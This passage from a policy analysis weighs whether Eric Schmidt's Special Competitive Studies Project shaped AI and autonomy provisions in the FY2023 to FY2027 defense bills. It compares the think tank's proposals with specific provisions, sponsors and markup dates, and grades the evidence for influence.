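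CNBC found no indication that Schmidt had broken any ethics rule or law. It also noted that the Commission was meant to be an outside group drawn from industry. Safra Catz of Oracle, Andy Jassy of Amazon and Eric Horvitz of Microsoft all served on it, and their companies had much to gain from government spending on AI. The complaint about secrecy is partly about the government's conduct, because EPIC wrote that Schmidt had filed a 38-page financial disclosure, far longer than those of his fellow commissioners, but that the government withheld all of it from a public records request.

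Commissioners could also abstain from particular decisions. VentureBeat reported that Horvitz and Andrew Moore abstained from two chapters because of perceived conflicts of interest when the Commission approved its final report. It named no one else as abstaining. Abstaining from a chapter is a limited remedy for someone with investments across the AI industry, because nearly every chapter concerned that industry in some way.

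On December 13, 2022, Warren (2022), a Massachusetts Democrat on the Senate Armed Services Committee, cited CNBC's report in a letter to Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin. According to a news story reposted by the blog plawiuk (2022), she counted more than 50 direct or indirect investments by Schmidt in AI companies while he was chairman, and asked Austin to explain the Pentagon's conflict-of-interest policy for advisory boards. She wrote that his investments and the lack of disclosure "create the appearance that these boards are yet another tool for influence-peddling" (Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren, 2022).

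Warren's letter suggests that Schmidt's name could make at least one senator who votes at the markup less likely to support a proposal. But the letter concerned his federal roles, and a conflict of interest would not prove that the committee had followed his advice. SCSP is also less open to this kind of scrutiny than the Commission was, because Schmidt had to file a financial disclosure to serve as a commissioner but doesn't have to file one to chair a private think tank.

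## Whether SCSP's proposals appear in the defense bills of fiscal years 2023 to 2027

Several AI provisions in the defense bills since FY2023 resemble SCSP's earlier proposals, but more in subject than in detail. This section sorts the evidence into three grades. Documented credit means a bill, a committee report or a provision's sponsor names SCSP. A close match means a provision shares wording, or an unusual figure or structure, with a proposal SCSP had already published. General similarity means the provision and the proposal share only a theme.

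### SCSP's name and the order of events

Defense bills sometimes name the source of an idea. The *FY2024 NDAA Emerging Technology Provisions Tracker* from Georgetown University's CSET lists a provision on AI guidance recommended by the Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor, and the provision's heading names that office. The FY2023 law contains the Advancing American AI Act, which requires the White House budget office to consider a particular report by the Commission when it writes AI guidance for federal agencies. Senators Gary Peters and Rob Portman introduced that act in April 2021, before SCSP existed.

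Web searches for SCSP's name turn up no bill, committee report or sponsor's press release that credits it with a military AI provision. This is weak evidence, because a search engine can easily miss one sentence in a committee report hundreds of pages long. Only a full-text search of all five reports would settle the matter. The Senate Armed Services Committee's FY2027 summary doesn't mention SCSP in its sections on AI, cyber and emerging technology, but it credits no other outside group there either. Lawmakers also have more reason to name an official auditor than a private think tank.

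The dates rule out more than the name search does.

| Bill | Committee approved its draft | SCSP's main military proposals by then |
|---|---|---|
| FY2022 | July 2021 | None, because SCSP did not exist |
| FY2023 | June 2022 | None published |
| FY2024 | June 2023 | Offset-X (autumn 2022) and the force design (May 2023) |
| FY2025 | June 2024 | The same two |
| FY2026 | July 9, 2025 | Also the January 2025 memos |
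| FY2027 | June 10, 2026 | Also *Offset-X Evolved* (September 2025) |

The committee finished its draft of the FY2023 bill three months before SCSP's first report came out, though SCSP's staff could have advised the committee privately. By the FY2024 draft, the original Offset-X had been public for about eight months and the force design for only a few weeks.

The committee approved its FY2026 bill by 26 to 1, according to the law firm Mintz (2025). *Pentagon Needs a Digital Command* (Waterman, 2025) reports that SCSP released *Offset-X Evolved* ten weeks later, on September 18. SCSP's report came too late to influence the committee's draft, but it could have reached senators before the October floor vote or the final negotiations. The FY2027 markup was the first it could have affected.

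### Proposals and provisions compared

In the table, "no match" means that SCSP's main military proposals contain no real counterpart to the provision, or that SCSP's proposal came later.

| SCSP proposal | Date | Provision | Known sponsor | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None among the ten Offset-X initiatives | 2022 | FY2024 AI bug bounty | None identified | No match |
| Protect AI developers' technology | January 2025 | Governing council for the Pentagon's AI office (FY2024), with new duties in the FY2025 Senate bill | None identified | No match; SCSP came later |
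| Make allied forces work together better | 2022 | FY2025 multilateral AI working group | Sponsors of the Five AIs Act | General similarity |
| Human-machine collaboration | 2022 | AI human factors initiative in the FY2025 Senate bill | None identified | General similarity |
| US leadership in AGI | January 2025 | FY2026 AI Futures Steering Committee | Rounds, for a closely related bill | General similarity |
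| No recommendations on lethal autonomous weapons | 2022 | FY2027 autonomous weapons framework | Coons and Reed; parts from Kelly and Subramanyam | No match |
| Joint Warfare and Innovation Command | January and September 2025 | FY2027 robotic and autonomous systems command | None identified | General similarity |
| US Digital Command | September 2025 | FY2027 under secretary for cyber, information and networks | None identified | General similarity |
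| Faster security approvals for software | 2022 and 2023 | FY2027 overhaul of the approval process | None identified | General similarity |
| Innovation budget of at least 1% | January and September 2025 | None in the highlights or AI provisions of the committee's FY2027 summary | None | No match |
| 20% of each service's procurement for evolving technologies | September 2025 | None in the same parts of the summary | None | No match |

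### FY2024 and FY2025

The FY2024 defense bill includes an AI bug bounty program, which rewards outsiders for finding flaws. It covers foundation models, the large general-purpose AI models that the military might use, and Axios listed it among the year's most notable AI provisions. The Pentagon had run bug bounties on its ordinary software since 2016, so extending them to AI was a fairly obvious step. SCSP wanted ways to defeat enemy AI, which is a different problem from finding flaws in the military's own models.

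The governing council for the Pentagon's AI office looks more like the senior technology committee that the Commission had wanted in 2020 than like anything in Offset-X. A year later, according to Akin's *Senate Leaders File NDAA Package with AI Provisions* (2024), the Senate's FY2025 bill gave the council the more specific job of identifying AI models that could endanger national security if an adversary got access to them, and developing ways to prevent that. SCSP made a similar request, that the Pentagon protect the companies building the most advanced models, in January 2025. Congress had already finished the FY2025 bill by then, so any borrowing would have been by SCSP.

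Akin identified the multilateral working group as a revised version of the Five AIs Act, which was already a bill in both chambers. The House and Senate defense bills contained identical provisions. SCSP wanted allied forces and equipment to work with American ones, but so did nearly everyone in defense policy.

The human factors initiative is a little closer to SCSP's interests. It would have the Pentagon's research chief make AI systems easier to use by drawing on cognitive ergonomics, the study of how to fit equipment to the way people think. But SCSP's plan for human-machine collaboration involves DARPA and sets a 2027 deadline, and the Senate provision does neither.

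Two other FY2025 measures came from the manager's package, so they are poor evidence about the committee. Axios' *The tech provisions in the Senate NDAA amendment package* (2024) attributes one of them, a center of excellence for AI-enabled weapons, to Chuck Schumer. The other, which would have set up advanced computing for military AI, overlaps with the shared computing and data system that SCSP wanted, but SCSP credited that idea to the Commission.

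### The AI Futures Steering Committee

The case for SCSP's influence is stronger in FY2026. Section 1535 of that year's law requires senior Pentagon officials to study how AI might develop into AGI, assess adversaries' progress, and plan how the military should use AGI and defend against it. SCSP's January 2025 memos addressed some of the same topics six months before the markup, early enough for a committee aide to read and act on them.

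SCSP asked for programs on the scale of Apollo and a close partnership with the leading AI companies, but Congress ordered something much smaller. The steering committee must meet at least once every three months and report by January 31, 2027, and the Institute for Law & AI pointed out that it has no dedicated staff or budget. Congress also very often responds to new technologies by creating committees of senior officials, so the committee's structure isn't evidence of SCSP's influence.

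Mike Rounds, a South Dakota Republican who chairs the committee's cybersecurity subcommittee, introduced a bill to create an "Artificial General Intelligence Steering Committee". Much of the mandate in the U.S. Senate's *Senate Bill 2604* (2025) reappears in the law, including the study of AI's trajectory, the assessment of adversaries and the January 2027 deadline. Rounds also wanted officials to examine new ways of paying for AGI, such as purchase commitments and loan guarantees. Congress left that out, which made the law less close to SCSP's ambitions than his bill.

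The dates also complicate Rounds's claim. He introduced his bill on July 31, three weeks after the markup, so the bill as introduced can't be the source of anything in the committee's July 9 draft. He might have written similar text for the markup and then introduced it separately, or the Senate might have added the provision after the markup. The House had its own version, and the final law drew on both.

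### FY2027: autonomous weapons and a robotic command

The autonomous weapons framework in the committee's FY2027 bill has the clearest authorship of any provision here. *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026) found that the text largely follows a bill that Jack Reed, the committee's senior Democrat, and Chris Coons introduced on June 8, two days before the markup ended. The Republican majority accepted their language into the base text, along with substantial parts of a bill by Senator Mark Kelly and Representative Suhas Subramanyam.

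The framework would write the Pentagon's existing review process for autonomous weapons into law. It would require that operators be able to supervise and stop a system, and that the Pentagon keep a central record of failures and near misses. It would also bar the military from using AI or autonomy for a decision to launch a nuclear weapon, a ban that lawmakers from both parties had sought in 2023. Liang linked the sudden interest in such rules to unease over the Trump administration's changes to Pentagon AI policy, including Hegseth's January 2026 order that vendors accept "any lawful use" of their models.

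Little of this resembles the work of SCSP, which by 2025 was complaining that the Pentagon was too cautious. The committee also urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology, though, which both SCSP and companies that sell drones would presumably welcome. Kelly also worked with Tom Cotton, an Arkansas Republican, on a separate provision that reflects another worry about AI adoption, whether using AI erodes essential combat skills.

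New commands were among SCSP's most distinctive requests, and section 917 of the committee's bill covers a proposed Robotic and Autonomous Systems Combatant Command, according to Common Dreams. Liang described the provision as a requirement, but the Senate Armed Services Committee wrote that the bill permits the Pentagon to establish the command. The command would train forces, develop doctrine and work through the other combatant commands. It would also have special authority to test equipment and limited authority to buy it, according to DefenseScoop's *Senate pushes DOD to create new combatant command for unmanned systems* (2026).

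Like the committee's command, SCSP's Joint Warfare and Innovation Command would have combined new ways of fighting with the purchase of new technology, and SCSP had proposed it well before the markup. But SCSP wanted one headquarters to modernize the whole joint force, while the committee's command would cover only robots and autonomous systems. Waterman reported that the 1% innovation fund would eventually become the budget for SCSP's command. US Special Operations Command is an older model for a command that trains its own kind of force and buys some of its own equipment, so an aide could have started from it without having read *Offset-X Evolved*.

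In December 2025 the Pentagon floated plans to cut its combatant commands from 11 to 8, according to Common Dreams, so it seems a little less likely that the department asked for a new one. The idea could have come from outside the department, but SCSP is only one possible source, and no sponsor has been identified.

The committee did not adopt SCSP's proposed Digital Command, which would have replaced Cyber Command and taken on influence operations and electronic warfare. It instead proposed an under secretary who would serve as both the Pentagon's chief information officer and its principal cyber adviser. This would rearrange civilian offices, although it would put cyber and information under one official. The committee also ordered an independent review of whether Cyber Command has the right organization and resources, and a report on emerging technology and "cognitive warfare". SCSP often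 uses that term, but so do NATO and many others. The Digital Warfare Corps does not appear in the summary's highlights or in its AI and cyber provisions.

The FY2027 provision closest to the original Offset-X is probably one on software. The committee wants a single, modernized version of the Risk Management Framework, the process behind the slow security approvals that SCSP had complained about since 2022. SCSP proposed reusable approvals and different levels of security requirements, while the committee's summary describes common rules across the services and a platform for monitoring systems in real time. SCSP and the committee agree about the problem, but it also frustrated many other people in defense software.

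The budget shares would have made the best test because figures like 1% and 20% are easy to recognize. Neither appears in the highlights or the AI provisions of the committee's summary, though the bill could still contain a smaller fund.

### Rival authors and private advice

A sceptic can point out that every provision with a traceable author came from someone other than SCSP. Reed and Coons introduced the weapons language, Rounds introduced an AGI steering committee, and the working group came from the Five AIs Act. SCSP's most distinctive ideas are also the hardest to find in the bills. If the committee had been working from SCSP's reports, at least one of their unusual details would probably have appeared in the bills.

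Some SCSP proposals will also resemble provisions in the defense bills by chance, because there are so many of both. SCSP has made dozens of proposals. The FY2026 law alone has a title on AI and emerging technology, with further AI provisions scattered through its 1,259 pages, according to Kraus (2026), in *Latest NDAA Supports AI Safety, Innovation, and China Decoupling*.

SCSP's defense memo also drew on other people's work, citing a think-tank study on using AI to rethink the military's command structure, a Defense Innovation Board report on innovation, and the final report of a commission on Pentagon budgeting (Special Competitive Studies Project, 2025). Senators and their staff could read all of these themselves, so even a bill provision that closely matches the memo might have come from one of its sources.

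Other groups claim credit for the same provisions. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an AI policy advocacy group, stated that it "helped shape both House and Senate versions" of the AI Futures Steering Committee. It also said it advocated directly for section 1513 of the FY2026 law, on the security of AI systems the Pentagon buys, and helped keep section 1533, on assessing AI models, in the bill through the final negotiations. The group has an interest in looking effective, and "helped shape" could mean drafting the text or only sending an email. Still, its claims name particular sections, and Lyons and colleagues made no such claim for SCSP when they reviewed three years of progress on Offset-X.

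The best reply to doubts about SCSP's influence is that private advice leaves few public traces. The name on a bill shows who introduced it, but senators get many of their ideas from others. SCSP could have suggested an AGI committee to Rounds's staff without leaving any public record. It also has a tax reason to avoid open lobbying, so its silence about particular provisions is weaker evidence against its involvement than an ordinary advocacy group's silence would be.

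This is a fair point, but it only explains why evidence might be missing, and it applies equally to every other think tank with a contact on the committee. Outside groups sometimes make their requests in public. In a public letter in March 2026, With Honor Action asked senators to include the Warrior Right to Repair Act in the defense bill, and in June the committee approved an authority for troops to repair their own equipment in urgent conditions. That doesn't prove the letter made the difference, since the act already had sponsors in Congress, but the letter is a dated request on the same subject as a later provision. No comparable public request from SCSP to the committee has turned up.

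### The FY2027 bill in December 2026

Congress had not passed the FY2027 bill as of early December 2026. Lee (2026) reported in *House Passes $1.15 Trillion Defense Spending Bill* that the House approved its version on July 22 by 216 to 212, a week after Senate Democrats blocked the Senate's version over the war in Iran. In mid-October, Cooper and Burke (2026), in *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization*, were still comparing the House-passed bill with the Senate committee's draft.

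On December 3, Senate Majority Leader John Thune took a procedural step toward a package that could combine the NDAA with short-term government funding and a farm bill. He said the text could come out that weekend (Rosenberg and Rainey, 2026, *Lawmakers Eye Year-End Megabill to Avert Shutdown, Fund Military*).

The final text may differ substantially from what the committee approved in June. The House committee's version would only have the Pentagon update its own directive on autonomous weapons, considering many of the same issues. Senate leaders also planned to use a manager's amendment to add three bills restricting China's access to AI chips and chipmaking equipment, according to a July report listed as Office of Senator Banks' *Tech* (2026).
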